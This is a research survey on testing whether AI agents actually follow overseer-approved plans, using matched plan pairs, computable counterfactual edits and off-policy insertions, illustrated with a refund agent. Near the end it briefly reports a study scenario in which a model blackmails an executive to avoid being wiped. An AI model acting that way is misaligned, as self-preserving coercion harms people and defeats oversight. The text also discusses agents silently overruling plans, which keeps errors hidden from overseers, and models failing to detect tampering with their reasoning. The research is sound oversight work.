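How a good executor should handle a wrong step depends partly on whether it can be sure the step is wrong. "Add the fee" is almost certainly a slip. A 20% fee might also be a slip, but the shop may have just raised its fee without updating the policy page. The overseer would then know something the agent doesn't, and an agent that quietly changed 20% back to 10% would be overruling a correct instruction.

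Some systems are built to fix errors. *RunAgent* (2026) describes an executor that first uses the task to derive conditions that a correct result must meet. It moves to the next step only when the current output meets the relevant conditions and contains no programming errors. After a set number of failures, a language model produces the step's output instead so that the plan can finish. This suits tasks where the conditions are more reliable than the plan. For the refund agent, the policy page and the approved plan disagree, and it isn't obvious which the agent should follow.

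Silent fixes also cause a problem when the executor is right. The customer receives $72, but the overseer never learns that the plan contains an error and may approve it again for an agent that follows it exactly. Flagging the error avoids this but takes some of the attention that plan approval was meant to save. A reasonable rule is for the executor to stop and ask before an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment, and to fix and report small slips elsewhere, such as a misspelt name in the email.

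For "add the fee" on the $80 order, the main outcomes are:

| What the agent does | Did step 3 have an effect? | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds $88 without comment | Yes, it determined the amount | The agent obeys, but the shop overpays by $16 |
| Refunds $88 and reports a possible error | Yes, it determined the amount | The overseer can correct the plan, but only after the payment |
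| Stops and asks | Yes, the agent did not make the payment | The overseer can correct the plan before any money moves |
| Refunds $72 and reports the change | Yes, the agent read the step and overruled it | Good, if the agent has permission to correct the plan |
| Refunds $72 without comment | Unclear | The amount is right, but the error stays in the plan |

If a tester counted only the $88 refunds, an agent that always stops to ask would get the same score as one that never reads the plan.

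## Swapping one valid plan for another

An executor that refunds $72 when its plan contains a wrong fee may have ignored the plan or corrected it. The tester can avoid this ambiguity by comparing two correct plans, because the executor then has no error to correct and no good reason to refuse either plan.

The refund plan reads the order first and the returns policy second. An equally good plan does it the other way round:

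| Step | Order-first plan | Policy-first plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the order | Read the returns policy |
| 2 | Read the returns policy | Read the order |
| 3–5 | Subtract the fee, issue the refund, email the customer | The same |

Both plans lead to a $72 refund, so the tester compares which page the agent opens first under each. That page will differ if the agent follows its plan and stay the same if it ignores the plan.

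One order may still suit the executor better, for example because reading one page first usually makes the other quicker to read. That was probably why one of the bug-repair agents kept reproducing bugs before patching them when Liu and colleagues reversed those phases. The two plans therefore need to be about equally good for the executor, as well as acceptable to the overseer.

### Building a matched pair

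Li and colleagues built 320 pairs of plans like this, two for each of 160 tasks. Of these tasks, 96 were in a simulated shop, 28 at a simulated airline and 36 in everyday applications. In one shop task, a customer wanted to change one order and cancel another. One plan began with looking up the order to change, and the other began with the order to cancel. In an airline task, the plans differed in whether the agent should search for the outbound or the return flight first.

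A pair of plans needs two lookups that are useful in either order and don't change any data. The refund task qualifies if the customer's message includes the order number and the shop has a single returns policy. If each type of product had its own policy page, the agent would have to read the order to know which page to open, so it couldn't follow the policy-first plan.

The two plans should then differ in only one continuous stretch of text, such as steps 1 and 2 in the refund plans. Because the rest is the same, the plans have nearly the same length, tone and general advice, so none of these can explain a difference in behaviour. *The Default Trap* uses this method on written plans, and *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) does something similar for robots by pairing opposite decisions with the same scene.

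The shared text must not favour either order of steps, which is easy to get wrong. In the refund plan, for example, a later step that began "Now that you have read the order, check the policy" would contradict the policy-first version. Li and colleagues found leftover wording about step order in one of their airline plans and contradictory content in one of their shop plans, and corrected both. They also revised 53 of the 72 pairs for everyday applications before the main runs.

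Each pair also needs runs with no plan, to establish the executor's default behaviour. For every pair, Li and colleagues ran each plan twice and the task without a plan once with each of two executors, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, for a total of 3,200 runs. Each task had two pairs with different wordings, so the results did not depend on one particular phrase.

### Switching a plan and removing it

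Call the two lookups A and B, and let p_A be the share of runs in which the executor chooses A first. Three differences then describe the plan's influence:

- Switching effect: D = p_A(A-first plan) − p_A(B-first plan)
- Removal effect: R = p_A(A-first plan) − p_A(no plan)
- Gap between the default and the other plan: G = p_A(no plan) − p_A(B-first plan)

Adding R and G cancels the no-plan term, so:

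D = R + G

This is true of any set of results, so it isn't evidence about how models behave. But it shows that removing the A-first plan measures only part of what switching plans measures. Measuring the rest, G, requires trying the B-first plan.

On the shop tasks, Luna chose A in 90.89% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with the B-first plan. The effects in percentage points are:

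- D = 90.89 − 0.26 = 90.63
- R = 90.89 − 84.90 = 5.99
- G = 84.90 − 0.26 = 84.64

Changing which lookup the plan put first redirected about nine runs in ten, while removing the A-first plan made a difference of six points. A tester who only removed the plan might conclude that it has little effect on what Luna does. Li and colleagues call this risk of misreading a small removal effect the "default trap".

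The removal effect was small because Luna already chose A in 84.90% of runs without a plan. Even if Luna had always followed the A-first plan, the plan could have added only 15.10 points. On the airline tasks, the default share was 89.29%, so the plan could have added at most 10.71 points, and it added 9.82.

With the B-first plan, however, Luna chose B in 94.01% of shop runs, compared with 2.60% with no plan, a removal effect of 91.41 points. So the same model on the same tasks can appear to rely on its plan hardly at all or almost completely, depending on which of two equally valid plans the tester removes.

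If every run ended in A or B, the two removal effects would add up to the switching effect. They don't quite add up in practice because some runs end in neither. Writing R_A and R_B for the two removal effects and p_O for the share of runs with any other outcome, the full relation is:

D = R_A + R_B + p_O(B-first plan) − p_O(no plan)

For Luna in the shop, this is 90.63 = 5.99 + 91.41 − 6.77. The last term is negative because fewer runs ended in some other way with the B-first plan than with no plan. This drop matters more for GPT-5.4 mini on the airline tasks, where the removal effect for the B-first plan was 91.96 points. Of these, 68.75 came from fewer runs choosing A and 23.21 from fewer runs choosing neither. The plan changed which lookup the agent made first and also made the agent more likely to reach either lookup.

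### Results for both models

The pattern was the same in all six combinations of task type and model. The first three columns of numbers give the share of runs that chose A, and the last three give effects in percentage points.

| Tasks and model | A-first plan | No plan | B-first plan | D | R_A | R_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Luna | 90.9% | 84.9% | 0.3% | 90.6 | 6.0 | 91.4 |
| Shop, GPT-5.4 mini | 81.3% | 75.5% | 4.4% | 76.8 | 5.7 | 76.3 |
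| Airline, Luna | 99.1% | 89.3% | 0.0% | 99.1 | 9.8 | 100.0 |
| Airline, GPT-5.4 mini | 95.5% | 71.4% | 2.7% | 92.9 | 24.1 | 92.0 |
| Everyday applications, Luna | 85.4% | 66.7% | 18.1% | 67.4 | 18.8 | 48.6 |
| Everyday applications, GPT-5.4 mini | 87.5% | 66.7% | 18.8% | 68.8 | 20.8 | 57.6 |

The switching effect ranged from 67.4 to 99.1 points, while removing the A-first plan changed the choice by only 5.7 to 24.1 points. Repeat disagreement was between 0% and 18.1%, so chance differences between runs are far too small to explain the switching effect.

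In the everyday applications, the two models had almost the same switching effect, meaning they responded to the plan about equally on average. But with the B-first plan, GPT-5.4 mini's repeat runs disagreed 18.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for Luna. That difference would matter to an overseer who needs predictable behaviour.

The averages don't show how widely the switching effect varied between tasks. For Luna, it was 55 points on travel tasks and 82 on tasks in the messaging application Slack. The difference is partly due to tasks like the hotel search, where Luna looked up prices first with either plan. Removing either plan or switching them would change nothing in that task, so a tester would be right to conclude that the plan did not affect the first lookup.

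### The default depends on how the task looks

A trivial change to the input can reverse what an agent does without a plan, so a no-plan run can be an unreliable baseline. Li and colleagues tested this on 20 shop tasks and 20 airline tasks, and added a third model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agent had to choose which record in a customer's account to open first. Record A was the first on the original list, and record B was the last. Software fetched the list and showed it to the agent in either its original order or reverse order, without changing the records or the plans.

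For Luna on the shop tasks, reversing the list had these effects:

| | Original list | Reversed list |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A with no plan | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Switching effect | 100.0 points | 100.0 points |
| Removal effect, A-first plan | 3.3 points | 100.0 points |
| Removal effect, B-first plan | 100.0 points | 0.0 points |

Without a plan, Luna nearly always opened the top record, but with one it opened the record the plan named, wherever that record was on the list. The other models' defaults also shifted sharply when the order changed, but the switching effect stayed between 96.7 and 100 points in both orders for all three models. The removal effect for a given plan therefore depended almost entirely on the arbitrary order of the records on the account page.

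Language models also favor certain solutions to logic puzzles, and which ones they favor depends partly on the order in which the puzzle lists the possible values. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave open models puzzles with two, four or six correct solutions and sampled 32 answers to each. On puzzles with six solutions, the most common one made up 58% to 72% of a model's valid answers, compared with about 26% if the model had picked evenly. Reversing the order of the values added 38 to 42 percentage points to the share of the solution that a simple search would reach first.

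The models were able to make the choices they rarely made. When Hou and Tang added clues that left only one solution, the models found it in 95% to 100% of attempts on average, including solutions they seldom gave without the clues. Luna likewise chose B only 2.60% of the time without a plan, but almost every time the plan specified it.

Order probably matters so much in these tests because the options are equally good. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models choose unevenly between tools that do the same job, partly because of the tools' positions on the list. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), when two listings were identical, putting a tool first raised its share by 72 points for two small OpenAI models. For one of these models, order had no effect whenever a limit on what one tool could cover decided the choice. A matched pair removes this kind of practical reason to prefer one option,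 so the default is likely to be sensitive to layout.

For the refund agent, the tester can control for layout by having the customer mention the order first in half the runs and the policy first in the other half. If the agent's default is to open whatever the customer mentions first, the no-plan results will then average close to an even split. Reporting the two layouts separately is more informative, because the average hides how strong the default is in each.

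### Plans that agree with the default

Removal works well when the executor would never do the planned action without the plan. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), a file told programming agents to mark functions with the comment "@tracked". The agents marked 67.7% of 529 functions with the file and none of 524 without it. Almost all of the marking must therefore come from the instruction, so the tester doesn't need a second plan.

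Most approved plans are less unusual than that and describe sensible approaches that a capable executor may well choose unprompted. Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, found both kinds of case in one model. They asked Phi-4 to solve puzzles about truth-tellers and liars with one of four strategies and read 100 answers for each. When told to make an assumption and trace its consequences, Phi-4 did so in 99% of answers, but it also did so in 88% without being told. When told to combine several logical relationships step by step, it did so in 81% of answers, compared with 12% without being told. The removal effect is therefore 11 points for the first instruction and 69 for the second, even though Phi-4 followed the first more reliably.

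Agreement with the default can also make an executor look more obedient than it is. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Qwen3.5 models the same questions with two instructions. One asked for the correct option and the other asked for an incorrect one. They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly under the first instruction and counted how often it still gave the correct option under the second:

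failure rate = P(correct option when asked for a wrong one | correct option when asked for the right one)

On reading questions for middle-school pupils, the rate was 96% for the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) and 4% for the largest (27 billion). The smallest model almost always did the usual task whatever the instruction was, so a test with only the ordinary instruction might not distinguish it from the largest. Asking for a wrong answer is odder than asking an agent to read one page before another, so the rates may not apply to plans. They are still a good reason to include a plan that goes against the model's default.

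The three first-lookup rates together separate these cases for the refund agent. Suppose its default is to read the order first:

| Order-first plan | No plan | Policy-first plan | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Order | Policy | The plan decides the first lookup, though removing the order-first plan changes nothing |
| Order | Order | Order | The agent follows its default under both plans |
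| Order | Order | Mixed | The plan has some influence, but the default often wins |

Without the policy-first column, all three rows would look the same.

### One sentence or a whole plan

The original pairs could not show how much of the plan the executor needed, because each pair changed one stretch of text and left the rest in place. Li and colleagues therefore did another 3,240 runs on 60 tasks. Some runs included the full plan, and others included only the sentence that specified which lookup came first.

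In the shop and airline tasks, the switching effect on how often the agent chose A was 86.7 to 100 points with the single sentence and 80 to 100 points with the full plans. The surrounding steps in the full plans did not reliably strengthen the agent's response and may sometimes have weakened it. For GPT-5.4 mini in the shop task, the switching effect on how often it chose B was 10 points lower with the full plan than with the single sentence (95% interval 1.7 to 20.0).

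Gemini was a clear exception in the everyday applications, where the plan had only weak control over its actions. Its switching effect was 25 points with the single sentence and 35 with the full plan, and it often made some other lookup first. With full plans in the shop and airline tasks, its switching effect was 98 to 100 points, so Gemini doesn't generally fail to follow plans.

Given these results, a large switching effect shows only that the agent read the sentence about priority and acted on it. A single instruction would have had about the same effect, so the tester still doesn't know whether the agent used the other steps, kept track of its place in the plan or connected one step with the next.

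### Control without a clear gain in success

A plan can determine an executor's first action without helping it finish the task. To measure both effects, Li and colleagues let 1,080 runs continue to the end of the task. They ran each of 40 tasks three times for every combination of three models and three conditions (two different plans and no plan).

In the shop and airline tasks, switching the plan changed the first lookup by 82 to 100 points. Compared with no plan, however, the plans changed success rates by only −6.7 to +5.1 points, and all 12 of the 95% intervals included or touched zero. In the most extreme case, Gemini on the airline tasks, switching the plan changed the first lookup by 100 points, but the success rate was 30.8% with no plan, 30.8% with the A-first plan and 33.3% with the B-first plan.

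We would expect similar success rates under the two plans if both orders are valid. The comparison with no plan is more surprising, because the plans also contained general guidance that might have helped. But there were only 15 shop tasks and 13 airline tasks, too few to rule out a useful benefit or a real harm. On the airline tasks, Gemini used about 91,000 tokens per run without a plan and 134,000 to 139,000 with one.

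Results varied more on the everyday applications, with changes from −19.4 to +8.3 points. Gemini completed every run without a plan but only 86.1% and 80.6% of runs with the two plans. There were 12 of these tasks, from four simulated environments, so a few unusual tasks could have produced much of the difference.

Phi-4 also changed its method without solving many more puzzles. Its accuracy was 47.2% when it could choose its own strategy and between 45.1% and 49.0% when the prompt specified one.

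### How far the result extends

Choosing which record to open first is a small decision. Either choice is harmless and the agent can open the other record a moment later, so it has little reason not to follow the plan. The near-complete control in *The Default Trap* may not carry over to decisions where the executor has a stronger habit. When Zhang, Wisniewski and their colleagues told a smaller DeepSeek model to merge statements into combined conclusions, it did so in only 32% of answers, compared with 2% without the instruction. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) likewise describes reasoning models that understand an unusual instruction but return to a familiar way of solving the problem.

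Competing instructions can also weaken the plan's effect. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models two incompatible requirements, such as answering entirely in English and entirely in French, and swapped which one had priority. Given one requirement alone, each model followed it in 75% to 91% of cases. Given both, the models followed the one with priority in 10% to 46% of cases on average, and they often strongly favored one requirement regardless of which had priority. Newer models may do better. The pairs in *The Default Trap* avoided such conflicts, but a real customer might write "please check my order first" to an agent whose plan starts with the policy.

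Task selection also matters, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks that offered a free choice of first lookup. Even within the shop, the switching effect for Luna was 98.8 points on a set of archived conversations and 75.7 on tasks added by screening for suitable lookups. Neither figure measures the share of all decisions that a plan controls.

GPT-5.4 mini prepared and reviewed the plans for the later experiments and played the customers in the full-length runs. An executor may find plans in a language model's style easier to follow than an overseer's rough notes. Gemini didn't write the plans and still followed them almost perfectly in the shop and airline tasks, so the effect doesn't require a model to read its own writing. These experiments didn't test plans written by people.

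Long plans add problems that don't show up in the first lookup. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that models will make mistakes over many steps even with a perfect plan and all the knowledge they need, and in the experiments by Oota and colleagues, few runs kept to the longest plans. Li and colleagues also kept the plan in the executor's input throughout, whereas in many live systems, software shortens the log when it grows too long and may drop the plan. Mehta and Datta came closer to that situation by replaying an agent's actions with the message containing its plan removed.

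A large switching effect on the first page would not show where the refund agent gets the fee. To find out, the tester would need to edit the fee step separately.

Swapping more important steps is possible but harder, because the alternatives are less often equally good. For example, a plan that emails the customer before issuing the refund has a flaw that is easy to miss. If the refund then fails, the customer has been promised money that never arrives. A careful agent might hold the email back, and the tester would again have to distinguish self-correction from ignoring the plan.

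A better choice for the last step would be to notify the customer by email in one plan and by text message in the other, provided the shop and the customer accept both. The tester could combine this with the choice of first page to make four plans:

| | Notify by email | Notify by text message |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order first | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
| Read the policy first | Plan 3 | Plan 4 |

Each choice then has its own switching effect. Comparing plans 1 and 2 with plans 3 and 4 gives the effect on the first page, and comparing plans 1 and 3 with plans 2 and 4 gives the effect on the message. If the first effect is near 100 points and the second is near zero, the agent probably followed the plan at the start but had returned to its default by the end. It could instead have an unusually strong preference for one kind of message, which the tester could check by giving it the message instruction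 alone, just before the last step.

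## Edits whose correct result can be computed

To find out where the refund agent gets its fee, the tester can change the fee in step 3 to 15% and look for one particular amount. On the $80 order, a 15% fee leaves $68, while an agent that trusts the policy page pays $72. The tester doesn't have to judge wording or intent, because a fixed rule turns the fee in the plan into the refund:

refund = price × (1 − fee)

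The same rule makes it easy to try several edits. Fees of 5%, 15% and 25% call for refunds of $76, $68 and $60. An agent that pays all three amounts is almost certainly reading step 3, and one that pays $72 every time is getting its fee from somewhere else. If an agent pays $65 when the fee is 15%, it has probably read the 15 but subtracted $15 instead of 15%. A tester who recorded only whether the refund changed would not be able to tell this mistake from the correct refund of $68.

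Answers often change without following the edit. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) replaced the right answer in a model's written reasoning with a wrong one. Across four sizes of Qwen3, 40% to 64% of previously correct answers became wrong, but the models gave the inserted answer in only 28% to 42% of edited cases.

An edit also has to change the computed result, or following it and ignoring it would give the same answer. *CTE-Bench* (2026) changes one symbol in the code of a simulated service, or overwrites a stored value such as a clock, and has models predict the next 40 responses. Running the edited service gives the correct responses, and the benchmark keeps only edits that alter at least one stored response.

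### Four tasks with a fixed rule

Somov and colleagues use this principle in *Breaking the Chain*, which tests twelve open models on four benchmarks. In each benchmark, the model first writes an intermediate text, and a fixed rule then determines the answer from that text.

| Benchmark | Task | Intermediate text | Rule for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a student's chemistry answer | Checklist of true-or-false items | Count the items marked true |
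| AVeriTeC | Judge a factual claim | Checklist of yes-or-no questions about the evidence | Derive "supported" or "refuted" from the checklist |
| TabFact | Judge a claim about a table | Query in a small formal language | Run the query on the table |
| CRUXEval | Predict what a Python function returns | Trace of the variables, line by line | Finish the calculation from the trace |

The test runs as follows:

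1. The model writes the intermediate text and an answer.
2. Software compares the text with the benchmark's correct version.
3. If the text is right, the researchers make a counterfactual edit, such as flipping one checklist item. If it is wrong, they make a correction edit, which replaces it with the correct version.
4. Software applies the rule to the edited text to get the target answer.
5. The model receives the original task again, with the edited text as the start of its own reply, and adds only the answer.

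In one RiceChem case, Qwen-3 8B marked seven of eight items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, the model gave a 6, as the rule requires. In another case, the model marked four items true but gave a 6, so its grade didn't follow from its own checklist. After the researchers corrected the checklist, which should have had only two true items, the model gave a 2. Somov and colleagues describe the original checklist as supporting a 6, which looks like a miscount.

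### Agreement before and after the edit

Let m be the model's intermediate text and y its answer, m* the edited text and y* the new answer, and C the fixed rule. The test has three scores:

- Agreement before the edit: the share of cases with C(m) = y
- Agreement after the edit: the share with C(m*) = y*
- Agreement on both: the share in which both equations hold

Agreement before the edit is a form of surface match, because a model could also achieve it by working out the answer directly from the task. The strictest score is agreement both before and after the edit. On RiceChem, AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, it was typically 18 to 23 percentage points lower than agreement before the edit. The gap was smaller on TabFact, where most models' answers seldom agreed with their own queries even before the edit. Qwen-3 8B's agreement there was 28% before the edit and 19% both before and after.

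This gap overstates the effect of editing. A case counts towards agreement on both only if the model gets two answers right, so ordinary errors lower the score. A model that errs in 20% of cases, independently each time, would score 80% before the edit, 80% after it and 64% on both, a gap of 16 points even though the edit made it no less likely to follow the plan. Averaged over the twelve models, agreement on RiceChem was 63% before the edit, 58% after it and 46% on both. The models therefore followed edited checklists nearly as often as their own. On AVeriTeC, agreement fell further, from 70% before the edit to 55% after it. A placebo edit, such as reordering the items of a RiceChem checklist, would help because it leaves the count unchanged, so any loss of agreement would be noise.

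Edits also spoiled right answers more easily than they repaired wrong ones. This is a problem for overseers, who usually edit a plan to fix it. It probably happens partly because the cause of the original mistake is still there. A model that misread a student's answer while filling in the checklist may misread it again while grading, and its own idea of the grade then conflicts with the corrected checklist. The design may also explain part of the difference, because only cases that the model had got wrong received corrections, and those are harder for it on average. There are also more ways to spoil an answer than to repair it, since a grade from 0 to 8 has only one right value.

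### Stronger code models and edited traces

On CRUXEval, the more capable models were often the least responsive to edits. The function's source code stays in the model's input, so a model that can work out the result from the code doesn't need the trace. For example, suppose a function adds 1 to its input and then doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace records the intermediate value 4, and the function returns 8. If the tester changes the 4 to a 7, the trace implies 14, but a model that works from the source code will still answer 8.

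| Model | Accuracy without edits | Agreement before the edit | Agreement after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Falcon-3 3B | 31% | 42% | 41% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 41% | 48% | 22% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 46% | 55% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 48% | 60% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 71% | 74% | 16% |

The two smallest models in this table don't follow their own traces very often, and they follow edited ones at about the same rate. Qwen3-235B follows its own traces far more often than they do, and edited ones far less often. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Llama-3.1 70B drops only 13 points from its own traces to edited ones.

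The refund task has the same weakness. An agent that is better at applying the returns policy needs step 3 less, so it could score worse on this test while making fewer mistakes for customers.

### When the executor can't work out the consequence

A model that doesn't produce the target answer may have read the edit but made a mistake in the calculation. Somov and colleagues checked for this with a tool-call variant, in which the model doesn't give the answer itself but passes its checklist, query or trace to a tool that applies the rule. The model counts as following the edit if the tool call contains the edited version.

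With the tool, the gap fell below 3 points for most of the eight models tested on each benchmark. The largest gap on AVeriTeC without the tool was 63 points, for Qwen-3 8B. That gap is 41 points in the per-model scores, so the comparison apparently uses a somewhat different measure. On RiceChem, the tool brought the gap within 2 points for the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but it was still 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B, because small models also had trouble writing a correct tool call.

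Somov and colleagues conclude that the failure to follow edits is largely computational. RiceChem is good evidence for this. The rule only requires counting, but the model had to state the grade without first counting in writing. TabFact also fits, since running a query over a whole table without writing anything down is hard, and the models often failed at it even with unedited queries.

Other experiments confirm that models can fail to carry out instructions they have in full. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models complete arithmetic procedures and computed the correct results with a separate program. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Part of the drop came from outputs with no readable answer, which became about 25 percentage points more common. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, models had to look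 up listed numbers and add them. DeepSeek-V3 and other large models that had to answer directly could look up and add no more than about six numbers with 80% accuracy, while GPT-5, which could reason first, handled 2,176.

The tool result alone can't show whether calculation errors or bypass caused a gap, because the tool both does the calculation and removes the model's chance to answer from the original task. On CRUXEval, bypass is the better explanation. The large Qwen models, which had followed edited traces least, gained most from the tool, and a model that can run a whole function can surely finish its last line from a given value. Somov and colleagues also interpret the CRUXEval result this way. The cause is less clear on AVeriTeC. They note that models seemed reluctant to revise a verdict there, which is not a problem of calculation. The published instructions also require the model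 to base its verdict on the checklist but don't spell out the rule for doing so, so some models may not have worked out which verdict an edited checklist implied.

Moving a calculation into software also has a practical drawback. In the tool-call variant, the tool's result counts as the model's answer. A live agent would read the result and could overrule it, but agents often accept wrong tool results. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted results from three tools. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each tool, and 68% of those from web search. With a refund calculator, the payment would therefore follow whatever fee the agent enters, even a mistaken one.

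### When the executor prefers its own solution

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* separates this preference from misunderstanding by scoring only the runs in which the model had understood the changed instruction:

score = (correct runs in which the model understood the condition) / (all runs in which it understood the condition)

A language model judged whether the reasoning model had understood each problem from the first 15 paragraphs of its reasoning. The problems were modified versions of well-known ones. In one, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows, but a reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and produced the Fibonacci sequence.

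Reasoning before answering made this worse for several models. Turning on reasoning mode lowered Qwen3-235B's score from 46% to 24% on modified competition problems and from 74% to 38% on modified puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on the puzzles, 70% without reasoning and 69% with it. Telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors raised its score on the competition problems from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the wording, so suspecting a typo was only part of the cause. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less rigid.

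If the edit is an error, of course, returning to the original solution is self-correction.

### When nobody has told the executor that the edit counts

In the standard version of their test, Somov and colleagues didn't mention that anyone might alter the intermediate text. A model that found a conflict between the checklist and the student's answer could reasonably assume that it had made a mistake when writing the checklist.

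They therefore tried two stronger instructions. In one, they told the model that someone might have altered the text and that it should give the text priority in a conflict. In the other, they called the text "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model that only compliance with it counted. Somov and colleagues found the gains limited and inconsistent. Agreement on both rose from 52% to 63% for Qwen-3 8B on RiceChem under the strongest instruction, but fell from 27% to 17% for Llama-3.1 8B. Most scores on TabFact hardly changed.

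The average hides a clear effect on AVeriTeC, where three of the four largest models followed edits much more often once they knew that the checklist had priority:

| Model | Agreement after the edit, standard instruction | Agreement after the edit, strongest instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 41% | 28% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 57% | 73% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 60% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 74% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 1% |

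Under the strongest instruction, Qwen-3 32B agreed with edited checklists as often as with its own (84%). It did this without a tool, so inability can't have been its main problem on this benchmark. Qwen3-235B's collapse probably has a different cause. Its accuracy on unedited cases fell from 40% to zero, which is unlikely on a question with two possible answers unless most outputs are unreadable.

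On CRUXEval, by contrast, Qwen3-235B's agreement after the edit was 15% with the strongest instruction and 16% without it. Lack of authority therefore doesn't explain why this model ignored edited traces, which strengthens the case for bypass.

An instruction to trust the text also makes the model follow its own errors in that text. Qwen-3 32B's accuracy on unedited AVeriTeC cases fell from 72% to 58% under the strongest wording of the instruction.

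An executor also treats text differently depending on who seems to have written it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) cites experiments in which models openly corrected wrong claims 23 to 93 points more often when the claims appeared in messages from a user, a tool or a memory store than when the same claims appeared in the model's own thoughts. Somov and colleagues put their edits into the model's own reply, so an executor may challenge an edited plan from someone else more readily than the models in their study challenged the edited checklists.

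### Training a model to follow edits

Somov and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to give the better one in each pair. Here the better answer followed the edited text, and the worse one kept the original result. If a model simply prefers its own solution, this training should change that preference.

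| Benchmark | Qwen-3 8B, agreement on both | Llama-3.1 8B, agreement on both |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 52% → 73% | 27% → 29% |
| AVeriTeC | 31% → 29% | 26% → 29% |
| TabFact | 19% → 26% | 17% → 18% |
| CRUXEval | 30% → 37% | 22% → 34% |

The largest gain, Qwen-3 8B's on RiceChem, came mainly from the model becoming better at making the grade match any checklist, not from a change of preference. Its agreement with its own checklist before the edit also rose, from 63% to 86%. Among cases where it agreed with its own checklist, the share where it also followed the edited one was 83% before training (52/63) and 85% after (73/86). On CRUXEval the same share rose from 55% to 62%, a modest shift towards using the trace. Llama's gain on CRUXEval varied widely across three training runs, partly because the model sometimes broke the output format.

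On AVeriTeC, training made Qwen-3 8B more accurate but did not make its verdicts depend more on its checklists. Accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, and agreement between checklist and verdict before the edit rose from 72% to 93%, but the share of cases in which they agreed both before and after the edit stayed near 30%. An overseer who compared only the model's original checklists with its verdicts would have concluded that it had learned to follow them.

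### Applying the distinction to a plan

These results come from open models, mostly of moderate size, that answered without a separate reasoning phase. Current executors usually reason first. This lets them work through the calculation, so fewer failures should come from inability, but it can also lead them back to a familiar solution.

The intermediate texts were also much simpler than a plan. Each had a known correct version and a rule that led to one answer, whereas a plan step such as "email the customer" can be carried out correctly with many different messages. The design therefore suits only plan steps that specify something checkable, such as an amount, a date, a recipient or a spending limit.

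The fee is such a step. Suppose the refund agent pays $72 when step 3 calls for 15%. The tester can change one thing at a time and see whether the refund moves to $68:

| Change to the test | What a refund of $68 suggests |
|---|---|
| Change the policy page to 15% as well | The agent can do the sum, so inability doesn't explain the $72 |
| Have the refund tool calculate the amount from a fee that the agent enters | The agent had trouble with the sum, or having to enter a fee sent it back to the plan |
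| State that the plan overrides the policy page | The agent had read the plan but didn't know that it had priority |

The agent might pay $68 when both sources give 15%, but still pay $72 when only the plan gives 15% and the instructions give the plan priority. In that case, it is either bypassing step 3 or overruling it.

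## Unnatural edits and resampling

If the agent refunds $72 when the plan calls for 15%, another possible explanation is that the edit was so odd that the agent didn't treat it as an ordinary plan step. In that case, the result is weak evidence about how the agent handles real plans.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls inserted text on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if it could not. A tester's handwritten sentence is usually off-policy, as is a sentence copied from another model or from a different run of the same model. In the studies described earlier, most of the errors that researchers planted in written reasoning were also off-policy.

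### How odd text changes a run

The model may ignore the inserted text. Macar and colleagues used a scenario in which a model handles a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive named Kyle will wipe the model at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair, and the model sometimes blackmails him. In one run, the model had just noted that only Kyle could start the wipe when the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this". The model went straight on to discuss Kyle's keycard.

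The model may also overwrite the text or become incoherent. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, had 19 open models answer simple questions and replaced every "the" with a random word as they wrote. When the word was "canoe", Gemma 4 31B began its answer about the capital of Australia with "Canoeberra", then corrected it to Canberra. Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. An edit to one plan step should do far less damage, because Cetoli's replacements recurred throughout the reply.

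Editing the plan can also break the format of the model's output. After small changes to its plan, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls as plain text. The model may also detect signs of tampering in the text and behave differently because of them.

### Whether models notice

Models seldom report tampering, even when it disrupts them. In Cetoli's test, they remarked on the odd word in 1% to 46% of replies, but stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1%. They usually gave another explanation. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, attributed "doormat" to a typing error in the user's question. An executor that encounters a strange plan step may likewise attribute it to the overseer's carelessness.

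Even when asked directly, open models are poor at detecting changes to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the reasoning texts they gave to four recent models and warned the models that the texts might have been changed. Accuracy was mostly a little above the 50% expected from guessing, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. Without the warning, accuracy was at chance. The models were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's, so they probably look for anything abnormal instead of recognising their own writing.

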